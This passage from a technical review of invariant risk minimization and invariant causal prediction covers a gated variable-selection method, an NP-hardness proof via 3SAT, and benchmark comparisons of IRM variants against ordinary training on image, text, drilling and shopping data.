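Over 100 trials, the neural version of FAIR recovered the five causes, while the linear version missed the angles. A nonlinear version of Peters and colleagues' method selected no variables. A network trained on all 11 variables relied on another sensor that responds to the target. When the researchers intervened strongly on that sensor, the share of variance the network explained fell by 0.2. A network trained only on the true causes kept this share near 0.91 under every intervention, and FAIR did almost exactly as well once refitted on the variables it had selected.

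### Training with gates

FAIR still has to choose among the 2^d subsets of the d variables. Gu and colleagues give each variable a random gate that is open with a trainable probability. They replace the on-or-off gate with a smooth approximation so that gradients can be computed. They gradually sharpen this approximation during training, which alternates between gradient descent on g and the gates and gradient ascent on the test functions.

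In a simulated linear problem with 70 variables and two environments, pooled least squares had a squared coefficient error of about 1.5 regardless of sample size. With 1,000 examples per environment, FAIR's error was about 0.01. Training was unstable, so the researchers also refitted the regression using only the variables whose gates were open with probability above 0.9. With 5,000 examples, the refitted regression was nearly as accurate as one given the correct variables in advance. In a version with 15 variables, IRM's estimates did not converge to the correct coefficients as the data grew.

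Another experiment compared FAIR with IRM on pictures of land birds and water birds, using linear classifiers on 500 features from a pretrained network. Background matched bird type for 90% to 95% of birds in one training environment, 70% to 75% in the other and 2% in the test data. FAIR did about as well as a classifier trained on data where background and bird type were uncorrelated. IRM did worse than an ordinary classifier trained only on the less biased environment.

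FAIR's main limitation is that, like the method of Peters and colleagues, it selects from given variables, so it is unsuited to raw pixels. Gu and colleagues say one could extend the objective to learned representations, but that even a linear representation with r features would then require at least r environments. They conjecture that no finite number of environments may be enough for a general nonlinear representation.

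### Why the search is hard

The need to search through sets of variables comes from the problem itself, not just from weaknesses in current methods. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple version of the problem, linear regression with two environments, where the covariances of all the variables are known exactly. The task is to decide whether any set of inputs has the same least-squares coefficients, not all zero, in both environments.

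They prove that this problem is NP-hard. If an algorithm always solved it in polynomial time, then every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time could also be solved in polynomial time. This would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof translates 3SAT, a problem known to be hard, into a search for an invariant set. A 3SAT problem has k clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables, and at least one condition in each clause must hold. Seven of the eight true-or-false combinations of three conditions satisfy a clause. The translation creates one input for each satisfying combination in each clause, plus one extra, for a total of d = 7k + 1 inputs.

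In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated and every coefficient is 1. Any invariant set S must therefore also have coefficients of 1 in the second environment. The covariances there are chosen so that, if S includes the extra input, this requires

5d + (number of conflicts with j) + ½ = 5d + ½, for every other input j in S

5d + ½·(|S| − 1) = 5d + ½·k, for the extra input

Two inputs conflict if they belong to the same clause or give the same variable opposite truth values. The equations allow no conflicts and require exactly k inputs besides the extra one, so S must contain one input from each clause, all consistent with each other. S must also contain the extra input, because without it the ½ on the left of the upper equation disappears and no whole number of conflicts can balance the equation. Each invariant set therefore corresponds to exactly one solution of the 3SAT problem.

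The problem remains hard when the data identify the correct rule, although the proof of this uses a randomized reduction. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find coefficients that even approximate some invariant rule with relative prediction error below 1/(20d). More data would not help, because the covariances are already exact.

If P ≠ NP, the theorem implies that no penalty or training procedure for neural networks can be both fast and correct on every variable selection problem of this kind. It doesn't show that training fails on a particular problem. FAIR did well with 70 variables, which have about 10²¹ subsets, though its gradient steps aren't guaranteed to reach the best solution. The theorem also doesn't directly cover networks that learn their own features from pixels. In the linear problem, checking a proposed set of variables takes only one regression per environment.

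### A relaxation with a search budget

Gu and colleagues also propose a method that is fast when the problem has additional structure. It limits the search to sets of at most k variables and minimizes

R(β) + γ·Σ w_k(j)·|β_j|, summing over the input variables j

Here R is half the average squared error across environments. To compute the weight w_k(j), the method fits a regression to every set of at most k variables that includes j, and measures how much the predictions differ between environments. The smallest difference gives the weight, so a variable that belongs to some small invariant set has no penalty.

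If every variable in the correct rule belongs to an invariant set of at most k variables, a large enough γ yields exactly the correct coefficients. For k = 1, each variable must be invariant on its own. This holds if the correct variables are uncorrelated, but can fail if the correlation between two causes changes from one environment to the other. The coefficient on each cause alone then changes too, so one needs k = 2.

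A smaller γ keeps part of the unstable variables, which can improve predictions if the new environment resembles the training data. In an example with one cause and two effects, both effects drop out once γ reaches 3.5.

The researchers tested the method with k = 2 on daily stock returns, where 199 input variables give 19,900 sets to check. They trained on two periods of 100 days, chose the settings on the next 200 days and tested on four later periods of 100 days. They scored each method by its R² in the worst test period, and an R² of 0 is no better than always predicting zero. For American Tower, a real estate company, the method scored 0.131, compared with 0.051 for the best alternative. For Simon Property Group, it scored 0.048, while all four alternatives scored below zero.

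## Results on natural data

IRMv1 has succeeded most clearly on data to which researchers deliberately added a spurious feature. On photographs, text and sensor readings, it has usually performed about the same as ERM, and the larger differences are often hard to attribute to the penalty.

### DomainBed and later benchmarks

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's proposers, published DomainBed, a benchmark with seven datasets, nine methods and three rules for choosing settings. They had found that papers on generalizing to new environments were hard to compare fairly because they used different datasets, networks and selection rules. When they implemented ordinary training (ERM) carefully, it matched the state of the art across all the datasets.

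Later comparisons include newer variants of IRM. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang and colleagues tested ERM and eight IRM methods on three collections of real pictures, using the same network, ResNet-18:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognize a smile, and the spurious feature is hair color.
- PACS contains art paintings, cartoons, sketches and photographs of the same kinds of objects.
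- VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, Caltech, LabelMe, Pascal and Sun.

The table gives the average accuracy over several test environments, with the gap between the best and worst environment in parentheses.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.38% (10.73) | 72.49% (10.15) | 73.35% (8.79) |
| VLCS | 63.23% (12.39) | 62.72% (12.74) | 63.62% (11.55) |
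| PACS | 69.95% (14.32) | 68.93% (14.99) | 70.31% (14.73) |

IRMv1 matches ERM on CelebA and is slightly less accurate on the other two datasets. BLOC-IRM, the two-level method, has the highest accuracy on all three, but it beats ERM by less than one point on each.

The CelebA task is only partly natural, because the researchers chose how strongly hair color correlates with smiling in each environment. They tested at 19 correlation strengths, as they did on Colored MNIST. ERM's accuracy differed by 11 points between the best and worst environments on CelebA, compared with about 91 points on Colored MNIST. ERM relied much less on hair color than on digit color, so the penalty had less to correct.

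For PACS and VLCS, the researchers trained on three of the four environments and tested on new images from all four. Three quarters of each average therefore comes from environments used in training. If IRMv1's one-point deficit on PACS came entirely from the unseen environment, the deficit there would be four points.

Yoshida and Slavakis measured accuracy on the test environments only, also with ResNet-18, and obtained a different ranking:

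| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.7% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 71.3% |
| VLCS | 57.7% | 58.4% | 56.7% | 51.2% |

BLOC-IRM is five to six points behind ERM in this comparison, so its small lead in the earlier one doesn't seem to carry over to other training setups. IRMv1 is 1.2 points behind ERM on PACS and 0.7 points ahead on VLCS. In the same experiments, it is 34 points ahead on Colored MNIST and 46 points ahead on Colored Fashion MNIST. Its large lead in the four-dataset average comes entirely from these two colored tasks.

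IRMv1 did not improve calibration on the natural datasets either. On PACS, the average calibration error was 14.7 points for IRMv1 and 12.8 for ERM; on VLCS, it was 22.8 for IRMv1 and 22.1 for ERM. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had reduced the error from 57.9 to 10.4. These figures suggest that the penalty made little difference to invariance on PACS and VLCS.

### From planted to natural biases in text

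Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when It Works and When It Doesn't*, tested IRM on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used three increasingly realistic settings: an artificial dataset with an artificial bias, real sentence pairs with an artificial bias added, and real sentence pairs with biases the data already contained.

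One natural bias was word overlap, since a sentence that shares many words with another often follows from it. The other was wording in the second sentence that makes it possible to predict the answer without reading the first.

All of the roughly 549,000 sentence pairs contained the planted bias, which agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The natural biases were less widespread. Word overlap affected about 52% of the examples and telltale wording about 82%, whereas every digit in Colored MNIST has a color. This difference is important because ERM can lower its loss on examples without the bias by learning other features.

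In the naturalistic settings, Dranker and colleagues struggled to get the model to learn complex features instead of the bias, and IRM performed only slightly better than ERM. Its performance also depended on the amount of data and the strength of the bias. They concluded that research on generalization needs a more naturalistic description of the problem.

### Vibrations in oil wells

*Domain Generalization for Time Series* (Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result. A drill bit deep in a well can repeatedly stick and then spin free, which damages equipment. Sensors near the bit can measure this but are expensive, so the researchers predicted its severity from one minute of measurements at the surface. They treated each well as an environment, training on six wells and testing on three from other fields.

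The table gives the error, averaged over five runs, after aligning the predicted and true series in time. The adversarial method trains the features so that a second network cannot predict which well they came from.

| Test well | Ordinary training | IRMv1 | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.122 |
| Second | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| Third | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.097 |

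IRMv1 reduced the error on every well, by 8.4% on average, compared with 10.9% for the adversarial method. The penalty may not account for all of IRMv1's improvement, because the ordinary model had a single output neuron on top of its recurrent layers, while the IRMv1 model had a further network of several layers there.

The penalty was also mild. Yahia and colleagues tried five values of λ between 0.01 and 1,000 and chose λ = 1. At this value, with predictions around 0.5, the penalty in each well is about equal to the squared error that rescaling the predictions would remove.

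When the researchers retrained two layers of the ordinary model on the first 10% of each test well's labeled data, its errors fell to 0.110, 0.060 and 0.100, matching or beating IRMv1 on all three wells. However, IRMv1 needs no labels from the new well.

### Shopping behavior as environments

In *RMBRec*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use people's past views, saves, shopping cart additions and purchases to predict what they will buy. They treat each kind of behavior as an environment. Their main method penalizes the variance of the risk across environments, as REx does, but they also tried two gradient penalties.

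Their names for these versions are confusing. Their IRMv1 trains the classifier w as well as the representation. Their IRMv2 keeps w fixed at 1, which makes it the original IRMv1 objective, not the excess-risk method of Khezeli and colleagues. The table gives, for three shopping datasets, the share of users whose held-out purchase was among the top ten recommendations.

| Penalty | Taobao | TMall | Beibei |
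|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 13.6% | 8.7% |
| Gradient penalty, w trained | 14.6% | 14.1% | 9.1% |
| Gradient penalty, w fixed at 1 | 13.9% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| Variance of the risks | 14.6% | 15.5% | 9.2% |

The original form of IRMv1 helped on two datasets and hurt on TMall. The variance penalty was best or tied for best on all three. None of these results measures generalization to an unseen environment, because purchases were also one of the training environments.

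On TMall, the choice of environments mattered more than the choice of penalty. Only 0.12% of purchases had a recorded cart event, so cart data contained almost no information about purchases. When Cai and colleagues removed it from their full method, the share of correct recommendations rose from 15.5% to 19.0%.

### Birds, faces and dogs

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) uses IRMv1 as a baseline for a new method that compares which parts of an image two classifiers use. The tests include Waterbirds, which pairs birds with land or water backgrounds; a CelebA task in which the label is hair color and the spurious feature is gender; and Spawrious, a set of AI-generated pictures of dog breeds whose backgrounds change at test time. The worst group is the combination of label and spurious feature with the lowest accuracy.

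| Task | ERM, average | IRMv1, average | ERM, worst group | IRMv1, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 89.2% | 23.7% | 84.4% |
| CelebA, hair color | 95.6% | 91.2% | 39.6% | 82.0% |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0% | 93.0% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4% | 64.7% | 54.9% | 35.2% |

The gains for the worst group on Waterbirds and CelebA are very large. On the hard version of Spawrious, where each breed appears on two backgrounds in training, IRMv1 is the least accurate of the seven standard methods tested. Its accuracy differs from ERM's by much more than the variation between runs.

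The invariance condition cannot explain the gain on Waterbirds. Land backgrounds appear in 70% of the pictures in one training environment and 51% in the other. But the published group sizes imply that, in both environments, waterbirds make up 11.8% of the birds on land and 38.7% of the birds on water. Background therefore has the same relationship to the label in both environments, so the exact IRM constraint does not exclude it.

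The gain may have come from other parts of the training, since Medina and colleagues drew examples at random for ERM but equally from each environment for IRMv1. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 21 points over only three runs. The CelebA environments are better suited to IRM, since 20% of the women are blond in one and 27% in the other, but the difference in sampling affects that comparison too.

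### Why the gains are often small

One explanation is that natural environments often differ more in their inputs than in the relation between features and label. A sketch of a dog looks different from a photograph of one, but both have the same label. Yoshida and Slavakis call the changes in PACS and VLCS diversity shifts and those in the colored tasks correlation shifts. If only the inputs change, IRM should improve little on ERM.

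Changes in the inputs can remove the benefit of IRM or make training harder. Ahuja and colleagues' covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST tests this directly, and IRM had no consistent advantage on it. When Zhang and colleagues added imbalances in the digits, colors and classes to the usual task, the accuracy of the IRM methods fell. For PACS and VLCS, the only evidence is a comparison with the colored tasks, which differ from them in many other ways.

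A related explanation is that the image nearly determines the label, so a network that recognizes the object has little to gain from the background. Choe and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST without label flips supports this, but only for digits. In the drilling data, the input is far from determining the label, because some vibrations never reach the surface and the two sets of measurements are often not synchronized. IRMv1 did better than ordinary training there, but because of the difference in networks, this is not a clean test of the explanation.

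Many experiments also have only two or three training environments, far fewer than the linear theorem may require. The number of environments seems to matter less than how much they differ. In linear experiments by Yoshida and Slavakis, the coefficients on the effects should be zero, and IRMv1's squared error in them rose from 0.21 to 0.69 as two environments were made more alike. Choe and colleagues found no benefit from more environments when the total amount of data was fixed. On TMall, removing an environment improved the results. None of these experiments shows how many environments would be enough for photographs.

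Researchers may also choose the settings using the wrong data. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that saved versions of a model with high validation accuracy often did poorly at test time. It suggests that the validation data contained the same spurious correlation as the training data, as held-out training images do in Colored MNIST.

The hyperparameter search is also coarse. Medina and colleagues tried 20 random combinations of settings from DomainBed's ranges, which allow λ from 0.1 to 100,000 and a warm-up of 1 to 10,000 steps.

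Validating on separate environments does not fully solve the problem. Yahia and colleagues held out whole wells while tuning the adversarial method, and found that the choice of wells strongly affected the measured error and the settings selected. Errors were lower when the validation wells resembled the training wells. The researchers averaged over three choices of validation wells to reduce this dependence. For the final comparison, however, they kept the version of each model with the lowest error on held-out data from the training wells.
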